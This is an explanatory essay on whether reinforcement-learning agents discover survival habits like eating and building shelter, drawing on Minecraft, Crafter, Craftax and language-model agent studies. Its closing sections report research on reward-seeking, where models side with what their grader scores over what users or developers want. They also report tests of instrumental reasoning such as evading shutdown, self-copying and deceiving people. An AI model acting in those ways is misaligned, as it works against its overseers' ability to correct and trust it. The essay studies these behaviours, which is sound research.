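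In each episode, the agent earned +1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of damage and gained 0.01 for each heart restored. Hafner and colleagues did not investigate whether the heart reward helped. It was small, since a player has ten hearts and falling from full health to death therefore reduced the agent's reward by only 0.1, a tenth of what it earned for one item.

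The game was also easier to control than the one Baker and colleagues used. Crafting took a single action, and the researchers adopted a block-breaking setting from earlier work because an agent that acts partly at random struggles to hold a key down. That setting removed much of what makes felling a log by chance so unlikely in the ordinary game.

DreamerV3 therefore shows that an agent can get as far as a diamond without demonstrations. It does not show that decomposed rewards are unnecessary, because its own reward was split across 12 milestones.

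The experiment is also a weak test of whether an agent learns to eat. Episodes lasted at most 30 minutes, and at the pace of digging and jumping assumed earlier, a player would still have 12 of 20 hunger points at the end. Healing would stop after about 18 minutes, so food would help only an injured player late in the episode. The agent had to survive lava, falls and monsters long enough to reach the later milestones, but each milestone gave a reward only once. An agent that had collected all the items it knew how to get would therefore lose almost no future reward by dying, whereas the hoarding agent could always earn more by living longer.

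Two features of DreamerV3 would help an agent learn from eating by accident. It stores its experience and trains on each step about 32 times on average, whereas the PPO agent in the same study discarded each batch after three passes. Its world model also learns to predict everything the agent observes, including its health and hunger, so it learns how a meal affects them. Hafner and colleagues stopped different training signals from shaping the model and found that performance depended mostly on predicting observations rather than rewards.

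A stone collector built this way would still have to discover its first meal. DreamerV3 mixes 1% uniformly random choice into its policy, so with ten actions, each has a probability of at least 0.1%. For a meal that takes five actions, the guaranteed chance from any given step is only 1 in a million billion. The agent didn't need this kind of search to reach a diamond because each milestone along the way was a short distance from the last.

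### What the human-level result in Crafter measures

Crafter rewards survival more directly than the diamond task does. Four of its 22 achievements are drinking, eating a cow, eating a home-grown plant and waking up after sleep, and the environment also gives small rewards for health. An agent that does well in Crafter has therefore received some reward for meeting each of its bodily needs.

In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained the first agent to exceed human performance on this reward. After a million steps in Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter, it earned 69.66% of the maximum, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for people. The human figure comes from Hafner's recordings of five experts, who averaged 14.3 out of 22 points over 100 games.

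The agent had a memory and practised both in the real game and in games generated by its world model. In an earlier version of the work, Dedieu and colleagues report a reward of 67.42% when the agent waited to practise in generated games until its model had been trained on enough real play, and 33.54% when it started at once. An agent that practises in a poor model can learn the wrong consequences for its actions.

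Apart from the small health rewards, the percentage is the average success rate across the 22 achievements. An agent that always unlocks 11 of them and never unlocks the others gets 50%, and so does one that unlocks all 22 half the time. Crafter's separate score uses a geometric mean, which gives the first agent about 9% and the second 50%. The earlier version of the agent was more reliable than the human experts at the achievements it could unlock, but it could unlock fewer, and it scored 27.91% on this measure compared with their 50.5%.

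Neither number measures how long the agent lived, because Crafter gives achievement points only for the first meal of each kind, and an agent that later starves keeps them.

An older, less formal result bears more closely on survival. Hafner trained DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor, for 50 million steps on the same reward. It learned to hide in caves from zombies at night, and even to dig its own caves and close the entrances with stones. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them from monsters and ate the fruit as it grew.

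Most of this behaviour earned little direct reward. Placing a stone earns a reward only the first time in an episode, so later walls were useful mainly because they protected the agent. Building a shelter was thus largely an instrumental sub-goal, and the agent learned it without demonstrations or a specific reward for shelter.

The agent had nevertheless learned the component actions from the reward. It had earned points for collecting stone, placing stone, planting a sapling and waking up, and it lost points as soon as a zombie hurt it. An agent that already knows how to place stones only needs to learn a better time to do it. Hafner's account is also qualitative, so it shows that the behaviour can emerge but not how consistently the agent used it.

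### One point for every step alive

A designer can reward survival itself and leave the agent to discover what keeps it alive. In *Inducing Functions through Reinforcement Learning without Task Specification*, Cho, Lee and Yoon (2021) gave an agent one point for every step it lived in a small artificial world. At each step, the agent had to recognise a picture of a handwritten digit to know whether it faced a predator, prey, rotten food or nothing, and it could stay, run or eat.

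A predator, hunger or sickness could kill the agent. Running improved its chance of escaping a predator and rotten food relieved its hunger, but both made it sicker. The agent saw its hunger and sickness levels only at the start of its life, so it had to keep track of them from then on.

An agent that could always see both levels survived for about 40 steps. An agent with a memory learned to survive almost as long, while one with neither a memory nor access to the levels lasted fewer than 20 steps. The agent with a memory also learned to distinguish the pictures without any training in classification. When Cho and colleagues fed its image network new digits, a simple classifier could identify the type of encounter from the network's output about 94% of the time.

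Eating earned no reward in this world and was useful only because it kept the agent alive to collect points later. So standard reinforcement learning can discover the value of food without demonstrations or a reward for eating, at least when discovery is easy. It was easy here because eating was one of only three actions, so a random agent would try it on a third of its steps. Lives were also so short that the consequences of hunger always came soon.

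Neural MMO uses a similar reward in a much larger world. Suarez and colleagues introduced it in 2019 as a game in which many agents forage for food and water and can attack one another. In their original experiments, an agent received one point for each step it stayed alive, so survival was again the rewarded aim and getting food was a means to it. The agents learned to forage, and those trained in larger populations spread further across the map.

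Applied to the stone collector, this reward would remove both the delay between a meal and a stone and the incentive to mine. Suppose the agent earns one point per step alive and nothing for stones. Every life without a meal then lasts exactly 200 steps and earns 200 points, however the agent spends it, so training would not reinforce mining. A random agent still eats in about one life in 510, and an average meal adds 100 points. Nothing else changes the total, so lives with a meal are easy to distinguish by their score.

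However, this leaves the agent with no reason to mine. If the designer restores the reward for stones from the beginning, mining earns two points on a step where other actions earn one, and it again distracts the agent from survival. Teaching survival first and mining afterwards might avoid this, if the agent did not forget how to eat during the second stage.

A reward for staying alive works best when staying alive and doing the task are nearly the same thing. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, point out that a reward of one point per step is enough to produce a high score in the Atari game Breakout. The player stays alive by returning a ball, which scores points by breaking bricks. A Minecraft player, however, can stay alive in a sealed hole without collecting anything.

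### Curiosity as a reason to avoid death

Burda and colleagues mainly studied agents with no game reward at all. Their agents earned a curiosity reward for reaching situations they could not yet predict:

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

Here φ(x_{t+1}) is a compressed description of the next observation, and f is a network trained to predict it from the current observation and action. The reward is the size of the prediction error, so familiar parts of the game yield less reward as the network improves.

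The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. Death then became an ordinary transition to the start of a new game, and the return included rewards earned after the restart. The agents still learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues attribute this to the restart, which took the agents back to an area they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, for example, losing the last life replaced an unusual pattern of bricks with the familiar full wall.

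Curiosity gives an agent more reason to stay alive the further it has progressed, because dying means a longer trip back to unexplored areas. Suppose familiar areas give no reward and the unexplored part of a game gives one point per step. At γ = 0.99, an agent that needs 100 steps to return there after dying loses about 63 points of discounted reward. If it needs only 10 steps, it loses about 10.

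A curious agent's incentive to survive depends on restarts being boring. An Atari game begins with much the same screen every time, but Crafter generates a new world for each episode, so death gives the agent a new map. Hafner tested two curious agents in Crafter for a million steps without any game reward. RND uses a network to detect unfamiliar observations and rewards the agent for them, while Plan2Explore uses a world model to seek situations where it expects to learn. Both agents counted rewards after death as part of the return, as Burda and colleagues' agents had.

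| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink | 9.3% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| Eat a cow | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Eat a home-grown plant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wake up after sleeping | 93.6% | 7.8% | 47.8% |
| Collect wood | 24.4% | 49.6% | 46.8% |

Curiosity made drinking about five times as common but hardly affected eating. It also made the agents less likely to sleep and wake up, perhaps because there is little new to see while asleep. A novelty bonus can therefore discourage an agent from meeting a bodily need. It is also a weak substitute for hunger, because an agent that has learned to predict its meals gets little curiosity reward for the next one, even though it needs food just as much.

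*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-TeC, a newer method for the same kind of world, which rewards an agent for taking actions whose later consequences are hard to predict. C-TeC trains one network to describe the current state and action and another to describe a later state, so that the two descriptions are similar when the later state tends to follow from the current state and action. The reward is the distance between the description of the current state and action and that of a later state the agent actually reached.

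If the networks learned perfectly, the average reward would have two parts:

H[S_f | s, a] + E[log p(s_f)]

The first is the entropy of the future state S_f, which is high when many futures could follow. The second is higher for future states that already appear often in the agent's experience. Together they lead the agent to places where it can reach a variety of states it has visited before. In a small tree-shaped world, a C-TeC agent tended to wait at a fork with several reachable branches, while an agent using an earlier method went on to the deepest point.

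This resembles the preference for keeping options open in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, except that here the designer has made keeping options open the reward. Such an agent would usually prefer to avoid death if death led to a single unchanging state.

Mohamed and colleagues trained a PPO agent with memory for a billion steps in Craftax-Classic, using only this reward and none from the game. The agent unlocked more achievements than a random agent and agents trained with three other curiosity methods, including RND. This is the strongest evidence here that an agent can learn many of a survival game's skills without demonstrations or milestones.

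It is less clear how much the agent learned about staying alive. The comparison adds up the success rates for all achievements, so it does not separate eating from making tools or show whether the agent kept eating. The C-TeC reward also has a very short horizon in this game. It weights a state k steps away in proportion to 0.3ᵏ, so a state ten steps ahead counts for about six millionths as much as the present one. Any incentive to avoid a more distant death has to come from PPO's own discounted return. Adding the C-TeC reward to a reward for items would test the hoarding result more directly, since the agent would then have both a task and a reason to try things outside it.

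### Hunger in full Craftax

In full Craftax, extra exploration has brought only modest gains, as the figures from *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* show:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| PPO | 9.3% |
| PPO with RND | 9.6% |
| PPO with an entropy bonus | 11.7% |
| PPO with RND and an entropy bonus | 11.7% |
| RePPO | 11.9% |

Adding curiosity to an entropy bonus made almost no difference. RePPO needs no bonus because it trains the policy on the expected best result of several attempts instead of the average result. Suppose one action pays 1, the others pay 0, and the policy chooses the good action with probability p. RePPO's objective is then

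1 − (1 − p)^m

where m is the number of attempts, which need not be a whole number. The best setting in Craftax was m = 1.2. Compared with the ordinary objective, this pushes p upwards 26% less strongly at p = 0.91 and 52% less strongly at p = 0.99.

For the stone collector, that would slow the drift towards constant mining and leave more time to eat by accident. It would do little to bring eating back once the agent rarely ate, since at p = 0.01 the push towards a good action is only 20% stronger than usual. All the agents in the table also received the game's rewards for food and drink, so even a large gain would not have shown that they could discover those needs unaided.

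A cooperative version of Craftax, created by Al Omari and colleagues, is a closer parallel to the hoarding agent. Its team of three agents has a miner, a warrior and a forager. Only the forager can hunt, grow crops and draw water, and it has to share what it gathers. The team earns reward for first-time achievements. After a billion steps of training with multi-agent PPO, most of the agents still died of thirst and hunger.

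The researchers then added 0.1 to the reward for each unit of food or water an agent gained and subtracted 0.1 for each unit it lost. Returns rose noticeably, whereas another four billion steps of training without this change raised performance by only about 2% of the maximum. Al Omari and colleagues conclude that the agents struggled with credit assignment, because food and water affect health only many steps after an agent obtains them.

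These agents began with untrained networks, so earlier training in diamond mining cannot explain why they starved. The result supports the Algoverse team's view that a weak link between food and reward is an obstacle. It also suggests that rewarding an agent for its first meal of an episode may not teach it to keep eating. But getting food is harder here than it would be if each agent fed itself, because an agent has to request food and the forager has to respond within ten steps. Some of the deaths may therefore reflect poor cooperation.

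The added reward was a mild form of decomposition. Rewards for gaining food and penalties for losing it cancel out, much as in potential-based shaping, so the added reward mostly gives the agent positive feedback earlier, when it obtains the food.

### Opponents as a source of new skills

Competition can also lead agents to discover useful behaviour that nobody rewards directly. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers earned the opposite.

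Handling objects earned no reward, but over hundreds of millions of episodes the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. Each team's progress then gave the other a new problem to solve. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps in place before the search began.

The barricades resemble a shelter built before nightfall, because the hiders had to build them before getting any benefit. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each episode, and neither team earned any reward in that period. The hiders learned to build in advance without demonstrations or a reward for building, so hide-and-seek is a good counterexample to any general claim that agents cannot learn to prepare.

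The hiders learned under much easier conditions than the stone collector faces. At every step of the search, they were rewarded for staying out of sight, which is exactly what a barricade helps them do. A single well-placed box could also block some of the seekers' views, so a partly built shelter could already be useful, whereas getting four-fifths of the way to a meal is worth nothing to the stone collector. The hiders also had no easy alternative, like mining, that earned high rewards while they ignored the boxes.

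Seekers that are learning start out weak and improve along with the hiders, which keeps the task manageable. Hunger doesn't adjust in this way, because an energy bar runs down at the same rate however skilled the agent is. Competition over food can also make survival harder to learn. When Al Omari and colleagues put more agents into an ordinary Craftax world, each with its own reward, the agents collected food and drink less often, which the researchers attribute partly to competition for resources.

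### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton make the most general case for learning such abilities from a single reward. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In a rich enough environment, maximising even a simple reward requires a wide range of skills, so a sufficiently good learner should acquire them without a separate objective for each.

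Silver and colleagues' main example is a squirrel whose reward is to be well fed. To stay well fed all year, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to store them, remember the places and keep other squirrels from stealing them. They also imagine an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, build tools and persuade people to help. By the same argument, if the agent needed food to keep collecting, it would have to learn to eat.

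The squirrel, however, has an advantage over the pebble collector. Its reward is the relief of hunger, so it does not have to discover that eating matters. Storing nuts and remembering their locations are instrumental sub-goals, but eating is the aim, much as staying fed was for the agents in ForageWorld. The pebble collector is the harder case, and Silver and colleagues offer only a thought experiment for it, with no trained agent.

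Critics have questioned whether a single reward can express everything an agent should do. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew and colleagues argue that one number cannot adequately represent several conflicting objectives, and that natural agents have many separate drives. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues prove more narrowly that for some tasks, no reward that depends only on the current situation and action picks out the right set of policies. One such task allows a robot to travel in any direction as long as it never changes direction.

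Neither criticism explains why the stone collector starves. Its reward expresses the task well, but the policy that maximises it is hard to find. Silver and colleagues conjecture that powerful learners will find such policies in practice, but they don't guarantee how much experience this will take. Their hypothesis allows for an agent that lives millions of lives before it first eats by accident, which is too slow to be of much use to someone training one.

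Singh's earlier work with Lewis, Barto and Sorg points to a way of reconciling the two positions. In that work, limited learners did better with a reward that differed from the designer's aim. A squirrel's hunger works like such a reward. Evolution favours squirrels that leave descendants, but a squirrel does not have to learn to eat by counting its descendants, because selection over many generations has given it a more immediate reward for eating.

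## Language-model agents that already know they must eat

A language model's training text describes games, hunger and shelter, so the model can include finding and eating food in its first plan, before it has earned any reward. The agents in earlier experiments, by contrast, had to eat by accident before training could reinforce eating.

Suppose a language model controls the stone collector, and its instructions list the rules. It can work out that in a 1,000-step episode it will collect 980 stones if it eats four times and 200 if it never eats. If it has a 90% chance of eating each meal in time, it averages about 804 stones without training. About a third of its lives end in starvation, so there would also be many fed and starved lives to compare during training.

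A language model might answer every question about hunger correctly and still let its player starve, because it doesn't check the hunger bar or can't catch a cow. If it does feed its player when told to win the game, it may only be using what it learned in earlier training, which wouldn't show that reward could have taught it to eat.

### Four agents and one dragon

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents running Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model into a newly generated world. They told the agents to defeat the Ender Dragon, the monster at the end of the game. The instructions covered general working habits, such as checking the result of each action and recording lessons for teammates, but no game strategy.

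Each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs, for example to walk somewhere and mine the iron nearby, and reading the text that came back. The agents did not see the screen or press keys. The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

After ten minutes, the language-model agents began dividing up the work, and one went looking for food, beds and flint. It soon brought back bread. Nobody had told the agents to find food or rewarded them for finding it, so the idea must have come from what the model already knew.

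The agents also built shelters, but mainly to hunt from. The team needed pearls dropped by Endermen, monsters that teleport towards any player who looks at them. Endermen are nearly three blocks tall and cannot fit under a two-block ceiling, so three agents built low bunkers and let the Endermen come to them. Within five and a half hours the team had 15 pearls. In the hide-and-seek experiment, agents that started without such knowledge needed roughly 25 million episodes to learn to build barricades.

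Some knowledge took much longer to affect what the agents did. The dragon kept returning to full health because ten crystals were healing it, which Minecraft guides routinely explain. The team reached the dragon's world after about 13 hours, but no agent pointed out the crystals and worked out how to reach them until hour 21. The dragon died about five and a half hours after the agents worked out the last part of that plan.

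The agents were also bad at staying alive. The four players died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes each, mostly because of monsters. The game continued while the model was reading and thinking, and each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, which probably made some of these deaths more likely. The agents wrote some protection for themselves, including a background loop that kept a player afloat in water.

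Most lives ended long before the hunger bar could run out, so the agents had little reason to eat except to heal. They also played on Easy difficulty, where starvation could not have killed them. Faldor and colleagues mention two other recent dragon kills by AI agents, one on Normal difficulty and one on Peaceful. None of the three runs used Hard, where hunger alone can kill.

### Deaths that cost little and deaths that helped

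The agents worked hard to recover the items that dead players dropped. One agent drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, which open the portal to the dragon. It and another agent sent a teammate the exact location and the time the Eyes would vanish, and the teammate picked up all twelve with two and a half minutes to spare. Bringing one of their ingredients back from the Nether, a dangerous underworld, had taken the team more than six hours, so the rescue may have saved a lot of work.

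At other times the agents died on purpose. A player who dies in the dragon's world reappears at its bed in the ordinary world, so jumping into the void is a quick way out. About seventeen and a half hours into the run, the dragon was stuck, and all four agents jumped within six minutes. Once no players were left there, the game unloaded the dragon's world and reset the dragon.

Those four jumps would have lost the agents 1,200 points under the Algoverse team's survival reward, which deducts 300 points per death, but they were useful for the agents' actual aim. The agents were treating survival as an instrumental sub-goal, something to protect when death would set them back and give up when death helped. They may not have invented the trick, since human players use it too.

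### What the interface supplied

The agents controlled their players through Mineflayer, an open-source programming library, with an add-on that plans routes around obstacles. The library also lists the exact blocks and creatures nearby, including those behind solid rock, and it gave the agents the dragon's internal state. A human player has to find much of this by looking and can never see some of it.

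*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such information helps. Six language models were given commands for tasks such as collecting a type of block. In the restricted version, the commands could use only what the player had recently seen or touched. In the open version, they could also use information about hidden blocks and creatures nearby, much as Mineflayer's commands can.

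With an hour of game time, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of restricted runs and 76% to 94% of open runs. The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, never entered the Nether in restricted runs but did so in 52% of open runs. Mineflayer may therefore account for much of the Gemini team's success at finding resources.

The same help probably makes it easier to find food. In a separate task, the models had to collect as many types of item as possible. In the open version, five of the six models collected 52% to 69% more of the types that depend on creatures or loot, which include meat.

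The main EviCraft task is called "Survival", but it scores 22 technological milestones, from the first log to an active portal to the dragon's world. Eating earns nothing, players respawn, and they keep their milestones after they die. Yi and colleagues also ran parts of the route as isolated stages that end at the first death, which makes them more informative about staying alive. The table shows results for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, with 30 runs of each stage in each version:

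| Stage | Time limit | Completed, restricted / open | Died, restricted / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 10 minutes | 15 / 30 | 9 / 0 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 15 minutes | 11 / 30 | 1 / 0 |
| Obsidian | 10 minutes | 8 / 19 | 3 / 8 |
| Enter the Nether | 5 minutes | 28 / 29 | 2 / 1 |
| Find a fortress | 15 minutes | 7 / 23 | 19 / 7 |
| Blaze powder | 15 minutes | 2 / 7 | 28 / 23 |
| Activate the End portal | 20 minutes | 0 / 23 | 1 / 6 |

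Four earlier stages, which needed only wood and stone from the surface, produced no deaths at all.

Monsters caused 73 of the 108 deaths, lava 18, fire 11 and falls 6. Nobody starved, but hunger was hardly a threat because the game was on Easy, the stages were short, and the players in all seven of these stages started with food. The stages therefore test how well a language model avoids danger and provide almost no evidence about whether it remembers to eat.

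In the fortress stage, knowing where to go cut deaths from 19 to 7, probably because the agents spent less time wandering among monsters. In the blaze stage, the agent began inside a fortress with armour, a sword, a bow and 64 arrows, and it could load a handwritten guide to fighting blazes, which are monsters that throw fireballs. Even in the open version, it died in 23 of 30 runs. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fighting by issuing separate program commands. The agent had the relevant knowledge and a clear aim but lacked the ability to carry out the plan.

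### Whether reward strengthens what a model already does

Neither experiment trained the models on the outcome of the game, so neither shows how reward would affect an existing habit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics to predict this for language models. The prediction requires measuring, before reinforcement learning begins, how common a behaviour is (p) and how far its reward exceeds that of the alternatives. In the standard form of the equation, the behaviour's log-odds, ln[p/(1−p)], rise at a rate proportional to that difference in reward.

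In 1,000 attempts, a hungry agent that eats 10% of the time will eat about 100 times. An agent that eats with a probability of 1 in 10 billion will almost certainly not eat at all, so the algorithm will have nothing to reinforce. The second agent therefore needs far more than ten times as much training, even though its log-odds of eating must rise only about ten times as far to reach 50% (by 23, compared with 2.2 for the first agent).

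For the average reward R, the report gives

dR/dt = κησ_R

where σ_R is the standard deviation of reward within a group of attempts and κη is a constant fitted on a single run. If the stone collector always mines, every life earns exactly 200 stones, so σ_R is zero and the reward stops rising. For the language model that manages 90% of its meals, σ_R is about 275 stones. Over 318 training runs on language models, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual ones.

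Reward can also strengthen a habit that doesn't help earn it. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives actions a trait that has no effect on reward but tends to accompany good or bad actions. The trait became more common when it accompanied good actions, became less common when it accompanied bad ones, and could not change if no action showed it.

Counting meals is an unreliable way to tell whether training has taught a language model to eat for the sake of later reward. Suppose the model plays the 150-step stone game, where eating wastes five steps. Its careful plans include a meal and earn 120 stones, while its careless plans skip the meal and earn 90. Training would favor the careful plans and so make eating more common, even though those plans would have earned 125 stones without the meal.

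Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring what makes some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

Training on varied games might strengthen survival habits, provided that survival raises the reward in most of the games and the model already shows the habits sometimes. As a rough calculation, suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. If they all come from one game, all 1,000 can reinforce a trick that works only in that game. If they are spread evenly over 100 games, only 10 can reinforce that trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a habit that helps in every game, such as keeping the player healthy.

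These researchers are most concerned about reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will score highly and does that. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, suggests that reward-seeking can become the dominant strategy even if it starts out rare, as long as training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

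Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

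### Instrumental reasoning in OLMo-3

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) also studied the Olmo family, but tested directly for instrumental sub-goals. It gave 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think the same 76 written tasks, which invited behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying themselves or deceiving people. In one task, the model organises a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. GPT-4o scored each answer for instrumental reasoning.

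The model first learned from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code. The table shows selected points along the way:

| Point in training | Answers with instrumental reasoning | Share of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After comparisons, before reinforcement learning | 29 | 38.2% |
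| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The rise from 25.0% to 46.1% is weak evidence that reinforcement learning encourages such reasoning. Ten of the 16 additional answers appeared before reinforcement learning began, and the peak at step 200 is well above the measurements on either side. When a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the answers from step 200, it agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of them, which is not much better than a coin toss and below the 69% average across all versions.

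The later decline is more convincing because it continued over several measurements and the judges agreed on 88% of answers from the final version. A larger model in the same family also declined, from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% at the end. However, Alparslan and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), which may have cut off more of the later versions' plans if those versions reasoned at greater length.

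Even if the decline were real, we could infer little from it about the stone collector. A model gets no extra reward for avoiding shutdown when it solves a mathematics problem, so this training doesn't meet the first condition for learning to survive, which is that survival raises the reward. Training on a game in which dead players stop earning rewards could have the opposite effect. The tasks also measure what a model writes about a situation, which may differ from what it would do in that situation.

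To test whether reward can teach a language model a new survival habit, researchers would need a world whose rules aren't described in the model's training text. For example, the stone collector might die unless it touched a blue wall every 200 steps, with nothing in its instructions or the names of objects to suggest this. The researchers could reward it only for stones and measure how often it touched the wall before and after training, in both short and long episodes. If it learned to touch the wall only in the long episodes, where doing so increases its reward, hitchhiking would be an unlikely explanation. They would also need to turn off the model's notes between episodes. Otherwise, a model with a record of its players always dying at step 200 might test possible causes and discover the wall by reasoning, without any change to its weights.
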